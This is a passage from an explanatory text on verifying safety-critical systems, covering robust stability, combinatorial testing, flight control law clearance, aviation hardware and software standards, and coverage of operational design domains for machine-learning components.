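because the system is stable exactly when all the roots of $p$ have negative real parts. Suppose that each coefficient $a_i$ can lie anywhere between a minimum $a_i^-$ and a maximum $a_i^+$, independently of the others, and that $a_n$ cannot be zero. This gives infinitely many polynomials. Kharitonov's theorem states that all of them are stable if and only if these four are:

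$$\begin{aligned}
K_1 &= a_0^- + a_1^- s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + a_4^- s^4 + \dots \\
K_2 &= a_0^+ + a_1^+ s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + a_4^+ s^4 + \dots \\
K_3 &= a_0^+ + a_1^- s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + a_4^+ s^4 + \dots \\
K_4 &= a_0^- + a_1^+ s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + a_4^- s^4 + \dots
\end{aligned}$$

The number of polynomials to test stays at four however many coefficients there are. When $s = i\omega$, where $\omega$ is the frequency of an oscillation, the even powers of $s$ affect only the real part of $p$, and the odd powers only the imaginary part. At each frequency the possible values of $p$ therefore fill a rectangle whose corners are the values of the four polynomials. A stable system can become unstable only if some value in the rectangle reaches zero, and this cannot happen while all four polynomials are stable.

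A cubic polynomial illustrates the theorem. With positive coefficients, $s^3 + a_2 s^2 + a_1 s + a_0$ is stable exactly when $a_1 a_2 > a_0$. Let $a_2$ range from 2 to 4, $a_1$ from 3 to 5 and $a_0$ from 1 to 5. The worst case combines the lowest $a_1$ and $a_2$ with the highest $a_0$, which is the pattern of $K_3$. Since $3 \times 2 = 6$ is greater than 5, every polynomial in the family is stable. If $a_0$ could reach 7, some would be unstable.

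The coefficients of a real aeroplane do not vary independently, because one physical quantity, such as its mass, affects several of them. An engineer who treats them as independent can still trust a pass, but a failure may be a false alarm, since the polynomial that fails may describe an aeroplane that cannot exist. The theorem does not apply to testing combinations of the extreme values of the physical quantities instead.

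In *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen found that such corners can miss the worst case. They studied how a research version of the Harrier jump jet controls its pitch at seven speeds, with five uncertain quantities. At 110, 90 and 60 knots, the worst case was not at a corner. At 110 knots, three of the quantities were at or very near their maximum, but the aeroplane's resistance to pitching and its centre of gravity were close to the middle of their ranges. The worst corner was less severe, so testing only the corners overestimated the aeroplane's stability margin.

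According to *Flight Control Law Clearance Using Worst Case Inputs*, a pilot's worst input to a linear model of an aeroplane uses only the maximum and minimum control positions, provided that the aeroplane's state has no limits. If the state is limited, for example by a limit on the aeroplane's angle to the airflow, the worst input may also use positions in between.

### Few interacting factors

A microwave oven might fail only when its power is set to "High" and its timer to 20 minutes. Kuhn and colleagues use this example to introduce the number of conditions that must coincide to trigger a failure, which here is two. If testers knew that no fault in a program took more than two conditions to trigger, they could test every pair of settings and skip the remaining combinations.

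Kuhn and his colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions to trigger it. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports.

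To test every pair efficiently, engineers use a *covering array*, a table of tests in which every pair of values, for every two factors, appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the example of a program that has to work with two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests can cover all the pairs:

| Test | Operating system | Processor | Protocol |
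|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows | Intel | IPv4 |
| 2 | Windows | AMD | IPv6 |
| 3 | Linux | Intel | IPv6 |
| 4 | Linux | AMD | IPv4 |

The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with ten values each have $10^{10}$ combinations. Any two of these factors have 100 pairs of values, and each test includes only one of those pairs, so a covering array needs at least 100 tests. Kuhn and colleagues cite a software tool that covers all pairs for twenty such factors in 180 tests. Deleting half the columns leaves an array for ten factors, so 180 tests are enough to cover every pair of values that appears in the ten billion combinations.

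Covering combinations of more factors takes more tests. If each factor has $v$ values, an array that covers every combination of values for any $t$ factors needs at least $v^t$ tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination for any four of the twenty factors. Covering every combination for any six would take at least a million tests, and an oracle would have to judge each result.

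The evidence for this premise comes from diagnosed failures, and a fault that needs eight conditions is probably harder to diagnose than one that needs two. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. In the data that Kuhn and colleagues compared, failures in products already on sale were easier to trigger than those in software still under development, which weakens the common suspicion that the faults left in finished products are mostly obscure.

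Testing every pair of factors is sometimes clearly not enough. In NASA's software for planning a spacecraft's operations, pairwise tests detected more than 80% of some types of fault but only about half of the faults in the planning engine and the interfaces. The T188C first entered a flat spin when the load was aft and a spin to the left was held for a full turn. A pairwise table need not contain that combination of three factors. The premise that failures depend on only a few factors fails completely for a ten-digit combination lock. Whether it opens depends on all ten digits at once, so 180 well-chosen codes are hardly more likely to open it than 180 random ones. Someone can hide a harmful function in a program in the same way, by making it run only when many inputs have particular values.

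### Limited memory

A system may respond differently to the same input depending on what came before. Pushing a turnstile does nothing until somebody inserts a coin. Engineers can describe the turnstile as a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of internal states (here, locked and unlocked). The current state and the input together determine the output and the next state.

In 1978 the computer scientist Tsun Chow published a way to test such a machine completely, known as the W-method. The tester starts with a correct design and wants to know whether the machine that somebody built from it behaves in the same way. The tester proceeds as follows:

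1. Find input sequences that together take the machine through every transition in the design.
2. After each one, apply a set of further sequences, called $W$, whose outputs differ between any two states of the design. The outputs identify the state that the machine has reached.
3. If the built machine may have more states than the design, insert every possible sequence of extra inputs between these two steps, up to a length equal to the number of extra states.

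The machine must respond consistently and return reliably to its starting state before each sequence. If it then passes every test, it behaves exactly like the design for all input sequences, however long.

The result depends on knowing the maximum number of states in the built machine. If the design has $n$ states, the built machine has at most $m$, and there are $k$ possible inputs, the number of test sequences grows roughly as

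$$n^2 k^{\,m-n+1}.$$

Each possible extra state therefore multiplies the work by $k$. For a design with ten states and five inputs, the formula gives these values:

| States the built machine may have | Test sequences |
|---|---|
| 10 | 500 |
| 12 | 12,500 |
| 15 | about 1.6 million |
| 20 | about 4.9 billion |

Without a limit on the number of states, no finite test set is complete. The machine could match the design for a thousand inputs and behave differently on the next.

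Ordinary software can easily have too many states for the W-method. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if its generator control units had been on continuously for 248 days, because a software counter would overflow. A counter that measures 248 days in hundredths of a second passes through more than two billion states. Engineers are much more likely to find this fault by reading the program than by trying input sequences, because they can calculate from the counter's size when it will overflow.

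### The tested system and the one in service

A result from one aeroplane applies to the next one off the production line only if the two are similar enough. Identical copies of a program meet this condition almost perfectly, since they give the same outputs from the same inputs and memory. Physical parts vary, and a bench test of one chip covers only a single point in the permitted range of temperature, power supply and manufacturing variation. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to check the timing of an aircraft's custom chips across that range.

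Testing can also change the system. The T188C flew its spin tests with a heavy recovery parachute that crop-spraying pilots would not carry. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tested cars were physically the same as those on sale, but the testers had not listed being under test as a factor that could affect emissions.

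### Clearing a flight control law

All six premises hold when engineers check a *flight control law*, the rules by which a computer turns the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Designers often make fighter aircraft naturally unstable to improve their performance, so a mistake in the control law can destroy the aeroplane. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes how manufacturers show, before the first flight, where in the flight envelope the aeroplane is safe, a process called clearance.

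Engineers start with a mathematical model of the aeroplane and a range for each quantity they know only roughly, such as its centre of gravity or the effect of its rudder. They place a grid over the flight envelope and, at each grid point, calculate how far the aeroplane is from instability for every combination of the extreme values of those quantities. The aeroplane must stay a required margin away from instability, and Selier and colleagues attribute the size of that margin to practical experience rather than theory. If the margin is too small at any point, engineers may change the control law or restrict where the aeroplane can fly.

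A research group from 20 European organisations compared this procedure with newer methods, and *Advanced Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Fielding, Varga and colleagues, 2002) collects the results. One chapter, *Optimisation-Based Clearance* (Varga, 2002), replaces the grid of extreme values with a search. The computer starts from one combination of the uncertain quantities, finds small changes that would bring the aeroplane closer to failure, makes them, and repeats until it can find nothing worse.

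Varga tested a model of a fighter at eight combinations of speed and altitude and at 51 angles to the air. With five uncertain quantities, the grid method needs up to

$$8 \times 51 \times 2^5 = 13{,}056$$

calculations, and a sixth quantity doubles the number. The full list for sideways motion had 15 quantities, which would have taken about 500 times as long as the six that engineers considered most important. On Varga's computer, this would have increased a seven-hour calculation to about five months. The search covered the full list in about 15 hours.

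When both methods used the short list, they cleared almost the same flight conditions. The search over the full list found many more failures. One criterion concerned the risk that the pilot and the control law would work against each other and make the aeroplane roll back and forth. At one combination of speed and altitude, the grid had given the aeroplane the best handling grade at every angle from −2 to 12 degrees. When the search varied all the quantities, the aeroplane earned that grade only from −2 to 0 degrees. The grid missed these failures mainly because engineers had shortened the list of factors to keep the grid small enough to run, and the quantities they left out mattered in combination.

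The search can also miss failures, because it may settle on a case that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. On the handling criterion, small numerical errors disrupted the fastest type of search, which did somewhat worse than the grid. Varga obtained the best results for pitching motion with a slower type that took about 2.6 times as long. The industry specialists who assessed the methods thought searching was the most promising, but Selier and colleagues note that even a search of the whole range is not guaranteed to find the worst case.

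A later European project with Airbus extended this work to airliners, as Varga, Hansson and Puyou describe in *Optimization Based Clearance of Flight Control Laws*. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* divides the project's methods into two groups. Methods in the first group search for failures. Finding one proves that the aeroplane is unsafe at that point, but finding none doesn't prove that it is safe unless the search is certain to have reached the worst case. The other methods, like the one Bates and colleagues used on the Harrier, calculate a bound for a whole region. If the bound is acceptable, the region is safe, including the points between grid lines. If it is not, the region may still be safe, because the bound may be too pessimistic.

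Clearance also has to consider how roughly a pilot might move the controls, which adds more factors. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite, in *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, searched for the worst control movements and the worst combination of uncertain quantities at the same time. Some simple movements proved worse than the aggressive manoeuvre that engineers normally use. Searching for the two separately gave overly optimistic results, because the most dangerous movement depends on the values of the uncertain quantities.

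All these methods test a model of the aeroplane. A proof that covers a whole region is valid for the model's equations, but CORDIS warns that it may be wrong about the aeroplane if those equations are not accurate enough. Flight tests are done afterwards, partly to check the model. There are far too few to repeat the clearance, but if they disagree with the model at even a handful of points, engineers know that one of their premises is wrong.

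### Simple and complex hardware

The industry standard DO-254 divides airborne hardware into simple and complex items. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) classifies a custom chip as simple only if tests and analyses can together ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior", and as complex otherwise.

The manufacturer classifies a chip by how many functions and connections it has, how many internal states it can enter, and whether its parts work independently. These criteria correspond closely to the premises about interaction and memory. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) describes a simple microcontroller whose connections all communicate with one processor but not with each other. In a complex microcontroller, the parts interact and the routes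 that data take between them can change during operation, so a device made entirely of simple parts may be complex.

If a manufacturer uses a mathematical tool to check every possible behaviour of a complicated chip, the chip could count as simple under the wording of DO-254. The FAA still classifies it as complex because the classification depends on the design, not on how it was checked. Even a complete proof covers only the written requirements, and people are more likely to leave something out of the requirements for a complicated device.

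For a simple chip, the manufacturer has to define the functions, verify them completely and keep enough records to reproduce the device. For a complex one, it also has to provide evidence about how it developed the chip, showing that the requirements are correct and complete and that its engineers reviewed the design and traced it back to them. If a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, someone independent has to check the requirements, which must also specify how the chip should behave under abnormal conditions. The manufacturer still tests a complex chip, but approval also depends on the evidence about its development.

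### Software and structural coverage

Airborne software follows a similar standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets five levels according to the harm a fault could cause, and has no category for software simple enough to approve through testing alone. The strictest, level A, applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic and has 71 objectives for planning, requirements, design, reviews, testing and record-keeping. Level D, for minor failures, has 26.

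*Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a guide from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors. Regulators therefore rely on the development process. A well-run process should leave fewer errors in the software, but nobody can convert 71 completed objectives into a probability of failure per hour.

DO-178C also requires engineers to measure *structural coverage*, meaning how much of the program ran during the tests. They must write the tests from the requirements and then look for code that no test has run. Such code may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

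At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a stick pusher might act only if the left and right sensors both report a stall and the pilot has not disconnected it. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests satisfy MC/DC: one in which all three conditions hold, and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* sets out five steps a regulator can use to check a manufacturer's claim by hand, without a coverage tool.

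Complete structural coverage does not mean that the tests have covered the input space. A line that divides one number by another counts as covered after a single test with a divisor of 5, but it will still fail when the divisor is 0. Tests could have run Ariane 5's faulty conversion thousands of times at lower speeds without a failure. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If nobody considered what the pusher should do when ice blocks both sensors, no code handles that case, and coverage can still be complete. Similarly, the FAA says that coverage of a chip's design code does not show that the tests of its requirements are complete.

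Structural coverage reveals even less about a neural network. The program multiplies and adds the same arrays of numbers whatever the input, so a single photograph may run nearly every line. The network stores what it has learned in those numbers, and the statements and decisions that engineers count under DO-178C are almost the same in a good network as in a useless one.

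## Bounding the inputs of a machine learning component

Measuring how much of the code runs during testing reveals little about a neural network, so aviation regulators look at the conditions in which the network operates. The manufacturer states the conditions in which operators may use the network, describes them with a limited number of parameters, and shows that its data cover them. If this works, testers have a bounded list of conditions to test, as they do for an ordinary aeroplane.

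### The operational design domain

The stated conditions form the network's *operational design domain* (ODD), a term that comes from self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits on surroundings, place, time of day, roads and traffic (quoted in Sahu and Carlan, 2024, *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*). For example, a car might drive itself only on motorways in daylight and dry weather. EASA uses the term for any AI-based system and for the part of a system that contains the trained model.

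To count conditions, engineers have to turn this description into parameters with ranges and record how the parameters depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Engineers may also specify a distribution, meaning how often each value should occur in the data.

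Suppose an aeroplane uses a camera to find the runway on approach, and the camera's makers describe its operational design domain (ODD) with six parameters of five values each.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 km |
| Visibility | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 km |
| Angle of approach | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4 degrees |
| Sideways position | far left, left, centred, right, far right |
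| Light | high sun, low sun ahead, low sun behind, overcast, dusk |
| Runway surface | dry, damp, flooded, patchy snow, full snow |

Each combination of values is one cell of the ODD, and there are

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

cells. A data set with at least one image in every cell covers the ODD completely. Covering only the pairs of values takes far fewer images, since a covering array of just 25 can include every pair for all six parameters.

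The relations between parameters reduce the number of cells. For example, a runway 4 km away is out of sight when the visibility is 2 km. Ten of the 25 combinations of distance and visibility hide the runway, and removing them leaves 9,375 cells. But this also removes some of the best tests for false detections, in which the camera reports a runway where none is visible.

### Completeness and representativeness

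EASA set out what it expects in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in April 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves out the most autonomous ones. It is guidance, and it calls its means of compliance "anticipated". Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, pick out four items that concern the ODD:

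- DA-04: the applicant records what quality the data must have for each parameter, and where the data came from;
- DM-07-2: the data follow the distribution prescribed for the input space;
- DM-08: the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness";
- LM-16: the tests cover pairs of parameter values.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a standard on the same subject. The 2026 coverage studies described below build on EASA's paper.

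A data set is complete if it contains every relevant combination, and representative if it contains them in the right proportions. A representative sample is suitable for estimating the average failure rate, but it contains too few rare conditions to search for the worst case. Testers therefore have to add rare cases, but few enough that they don't distort the proportions.

EASA does not specify how finely to divide the ODD, or how close to the prescribed distribution is close enough. In 2023, it tried out the idea with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace by checking that each part of a small ODD contained enough examples. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026) notes that the partners judged the result by looking at a plot. The paper proposes a measure of completeness, and the group's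 August study proposes one of representativeness. The completeness measure requires every relevant combination, not just every pair, which raises the number of images needed for the runway camera from 25 to 15,625.

### Counting the cells of a collision-avoidance system

Researchers at the German Aerospace Centre tried their method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system in which a neural network advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe each encounter.

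| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possibilities | 9 |

Multiplying the number of bins for each variable gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues first reduced this to 192,000 by giving two variables a single bin each. The first was the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in all their simulations. The second was the previous advice, because it does not describe where the aircraft are.

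They then removed encounters that could not end in a near collision, which they defined as passing within 100 feet vertically. An aeroplane that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute covers 53.3 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is therefore

$$h_{\text{max}}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

With ten seconds left this comes to 633 feet, and after about 26 seconds it reaches the full 1,500. A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The two rules left 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer than before.

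The group's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations filled 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%. Before the removals, the same data filled 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. So the method treats 69% of those filled cells as unimportant, probably because simulated aircraft that have avoided each other spend a long time moving apart. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage, since nobody had designed the simulations for it. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can use to create new simulations.

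The researchers' claim that the reduction is conservative, discarding no safety-relevant combination, is hard to accept for the whole procedure. Fixing the two variables removed 99.7% of the original cells, and this was a choice rather than a physical constraint. Real aircraft climb and descend during encounters. If both can move at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 feet to 1,167, and an encounter at 900 feet that the study leaves out becomes dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that the formula would then need both speeds. The previous advice also matters, because it is the system's memory. Even if the data contained all nine kinds of previous advice in every filled cell, they would cover only about 0.1% of the original 55 million cells.

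Limiting the required tests to aircraft that are not moving apart causes a subtler problem. An aeroplane 200 feet below another and descending is safe as long as it keeps descending. A faulty network could output an instruction to climb, and no required test would catch the error.

A cell counts as covered once a single simulated state falls in it, even if the network's advice there was wrong. The researchers call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety and describe their study as a proof of concept. They have not yet tried the method on an ODD with many parameters, which would first require merging related ones, such as the type and intensity of rain. The method also cannot yet handle parameters whose values have no natural order.

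### Checking the proportions

In the August study, Stefani and colleagues compared each parameter's data with a target distribution. They started with the chi-squared test, which EASA's paper mentions. The test's statistic grows with sample size, so with this many rows it rejected even a parameter whose data matched the target almost perfectly.

They replaced it with two measures of how large the mismatch is, whatever the sample size. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

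$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the target share of bin $x$ and $Q(x)$ its share of the data. If half the images should show day and half night, a set with 60% day images has a divergence of 0.02, and a set with 90% has one of 0.51. The researchers rate anything below 0.05 as excellent and anything from 0.5 up as a failure. These limits are their own, since EASA gives none.

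They applied the measures to a vertical system like the one above and to a horizontal system that advises turns. Eight parameters varied in the data.

| System | Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 |
| Vertical | Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Horizontal | Distance | 100% | 0.02 |
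| Horizontal | Bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 |
| Horizontal | Other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.04 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 |

Four of the eight fail. The altitude data fill nearly 90% of their bins, but most lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target is spread much more widely. The target may be wrong, because the researchers chose it by judgement and accept that real encounters probably do cluster at small altitude differences. The same data score well on the other measure, Cramér's V, which is less sensitive to empty bins. Each empty bin adds to the divergence by an amount that depends on a small constant the researchers had to choose.

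The range of an ODD is also a choice. The April study lets the relative altitude vary by 1,500 feet in either direction and the August study by 2,800, although both concern essentially the same system. The researchers attribute the difference to scenario settings and say that the exact numbers were not their main purpose. The numbers would matter a great deal in a certification, because they determine what 100% coverage means.

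Checking one parameter at a time cannot reveal missing combinations. Suppose the runway camera's makers took equal numbers of images at each distance, but took every image at 1 km in 1 km visibility, every image at 2 km in 2 km visibility, and so on. Distance and visibility would each be evenly distributed, but the images would contain only 5 of the 25 combinations. Stefani and colleagues therefore check completeness separately, after checking proportions.

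### Deriving the domain from recordings

Experts usually write the ODD before development begins, and for a complicated environment they may not know the ranges, let alone how the parameters depend on each other. Christensen and colleagues, from the same group, derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Their method gives each recorded state $x_i$ a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into a score for any new state $x$:

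$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A state that scores 0.6 from each of two recorded neighbours gets $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. A state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that no more than a chosen share of valid states, such as 10%, should fall outside the ODD. If they also have examples of states that don't belong, the method narrows the nearby bells until those examples fall outside.

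The evaluation used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical collision-avoidance system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the results with the known operational design domains (ODDs) at a million further points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the 10% setting it recognised only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either ODD.

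Using the data's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains it, would have been worse. In one test the researchers excluded a region, and the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points there. Their method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% once they supplied examples from the region. It was less dependable with sparse data in five dimensions. At a fixed threshold, the derived and true ODDs overlapped by at most 3% under the default rule for the width of the bell curves, and by up to 59% under another.

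Christensen and colleagues warn that their ODD reflects where data are dense, not where the system is safe. It includes dangerous states that someone recorded and excludes harmless ones that nobody did. The loading rule for large aeroplanes also lets applicants narrow the set of conditions, but only to loadings at which they have shown compliance, a much stronger requirement than having recorded data there. Recordings will cover almost any ODD that engineers derive from them, so high coverage by the same recordings means very little.

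### What the parameters leave out

Sahu and Carlan examined a network that marks railway track in images from the front of a train. Their operational design domain (ODD) had labels for features of the scene, such as weather, roads and vegetation. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%). But the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the network's score for marking the track fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

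Fog is easy to name, but other details are harder to anticipate. Two images of a runway can share all six of the camera's parameters and still differ. One might show fresh white markings, while the other shows markings under black tyre rubber, next to a taxiway of similar width, through a raindrop on the lens. If the makers added ten more parameters of five values each for such details, the number of cells would rise to $5^{16}$, or about 153 billion, and the parameters would still omit details that nobody had thought of.

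A network may also rely on a detail that its makers consider irrelevant. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. A tester who listed only animals and their poses would not have varied the snow. The report also notes that systems in open surroundings can encounter new things, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, without leaving their operational design domain (ODD). Engineers then have to collect data on the new thing and retrain the network, and they may also have to add to the list of parameters.

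Even the named parameters are useful only if somebody knows their values for each image. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assessed a network that identifies vehicles from a surveillance aircraft, and some of the image records omitted the lighting or weather. Labels can also be wrong. If labelers get each of the six parameters right 98% of the time, independently, about 11% of the runway images end up in the wrong cell, since $0.98^6 \approx 0.89$.

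Sahu and Carlan propose a process that relies less on having a complete list. It borrows from defect-based software testing, where a good test is one that is likely to expose a fault:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and work out which kind of defect it could reveal.
2. Apply the measure, and collect more data if the result misses its target.
3. Test the network on the new data. If they are any good, its score should fall.
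4. Repeat with another measure.

Sahu and Carlan's other example was a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of them at first and 32.6% after they added artificial snow to the images. The process found serious weaknesses that tests on the original images had missed, but a higher miss rate doesn't prove that the new images are a fair test. Because their resources were limited, Sahu and Carlan altered existing images instead of photographing signs in real snow, and they say that further research has to establish whether synthetic data is adequate. They also concede that the process is only as good as the measures it uses.

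### Combined disturbances

A network that handles fog and motion blur separately may still fail when they occur together. In *TestifAI*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) investigated whether tests of one or two disturbances can predict the effect of three or four combined. They used four image networks and one that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Each disturbance, such as blur or added typing errors, had six severity levels, including none.

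Three disturbances, each with six severity levels including zero, have $6^3 = 216$ combinations. Arif and colleagues tested the network on the 91 combinations with no more than two active disturbances and recorded the share of inputs that it still classified correctly. If the disturbances acted independently, the researchers could predict the other 125 by multiplying the results for single disturbances. A network that keeps 90% of its answers right under one disturbance, 80% under another and 70% under a third would keep about 50% right under all three. Because disturbances often interact, the researchers instead trained a second, simpler model on the 91 results to make those predictions.

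More than 90% of the model's estimates for the 216 combinations came within 0.1 of the true share, although the 216 include the 91 it had learned from. The researchers report that the error for averages over groups of combinations was generally less than 7%, but it reached 0.109 in the group where all three disturbances were at severity 3 or higher. The model had seen no combinations from that group. With four disturbances, the researchers needed 171 of the 1,296 combinations, and the predictions were about as accurate.

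This is some evidence that the premise that only a few factors interact holds for neural networks, at least for disturbances that gradually reduce accuracy. It doesn't help much with the worst case, because each result is an average over many inputs. A prediction that 95% of inputs will pass doesn't identify the one in twenty that will fail. The predictions can also be wrong if three disturbances interact in a way that no two of them do, so Arif and colleagues recommend running a few tests with three disturbances at once when engineers suspect this. Combining severe disturbances may also produce images that no person could recognise, and someone has to decide whether failing on them counts.

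### Coverage inside the network

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to avoid naming parameters by measuring coverage of the network's neurons. Tools such as DeepXplore counted a neuron as covered once a test input activated it, just as a line of code counts as covered once it runs. The tools then altered images to activate the remaining neurons. Other researchers adapted MC/DC, the coverage criterion for the most critical airborne software, to neural networks.

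Neuron coverage is only weakly analogous to code coverage. Engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement it implements, but an individual neuron has no requirement of its own, so activating it neither meets nor breaks one. Arif and colleagues cite earlier studies in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more errors and often led to unnatural images. Sahu and Carlan generated images to produce the patterns of neuron activity that their test data lacked, and their network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. A rate that high may mean only that the images no longer resembled stop signs, not that the added coverage exposed real errors.

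### Behaviour within a cell

The main objection to ODD coverage is that covering the parameters does not cover the inputs, which is a more serious problem for some systems than others. The five variables of VerticalCAS are the network's actual inputs, so fixing all five completely specifies the test condition. The runway camera's network receives perhaps a million pixel values, and the six ODD parameters only describe the scene that produced them. The two coverage studies therefore tested their methods where this problem is least serious.

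One test can represent a cell only if the network behaves regularly within it. The National Academies make the same point about training data. Nobody can collect every possible input, so safety depends on assuming that the right response to an input between two examples lies between the responses to those examples. Some machine learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption. Sahu and Carlan found a clear violation when they added noise to traffic-sign images, calculated to make the network detect a stop sign where there was none. The noise had this effect on 25.82% of the images. It did not change the weather, the lighting or the size of the sign, so every altered image remained in its original cell.

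Such noise is added deliberately, and a runway camera might never encounter it. Failures with ordinary causes can be just as hard to find. Suppose 1% of the images in one cell show a runway with badly worn markings, and the network fails on all of those images. A test set with one image per cell then has a 99% chance of missing the problem.

Testing more images per cell would help. By the same arithmetic as for test drivers, 299 random images without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99% in one cell, with 95% confidence. Doing this for all 15,625 cells would take about 4.7 million images, and the claim would again be about an average. Testers can save effort by further dividing only the cells where they find failures, but they must first find a failure to know which cells to divide.

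Stefani and colleagues reply that coverage complements tests of behaviour but does not replace them. Used this way, it is worth having because engineers can see from the empty cells where they have no evidence. A monitor that detects when the aircraft leaves the ODD can add protection, although the National Academies warn that a monitor that relies on machine learning will also make mistakes.

For a network with a few numerical inputs, engineers can sometimes prove that a property holds at every point in a cell. For a network that processes camera images, they would first have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels belong to the cell. The National Academies consider it unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car.

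## Bounding the worst case by attack and by proof

Testers who cannot try every point in a region can still trap its worst case between two numbers. Any bad input they find gives a lower bound, and a proof that no input can do worse than some value $U$ gives an upper bound. If $g(x)$ must not exceed a limit $c$, and $T$ is again the set of tested inputs, then

$$\max_{t \in T} g(t) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} g(x) \;\le\; U.$$

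The system fails if the left side exceeds $c$ and passes if $U$ is at most $c$. Otherwise, the testers need a better search or a tighter proof.

### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who write real-time software have long worked with both bounds. An engine controller that calculates the right amount of fuel too late is as useless as one that calculates the wrong amount, so engineers need to know the longest time the program can take on a given processor, called its worst-case execution time. Suppose the controller has a deadline of 8 milliseconds and runs two steps, whose times depend on engine temperature.

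| Engine | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 4 ms | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Warm | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Hot | 1 ms | 5 ms | 6 ms |

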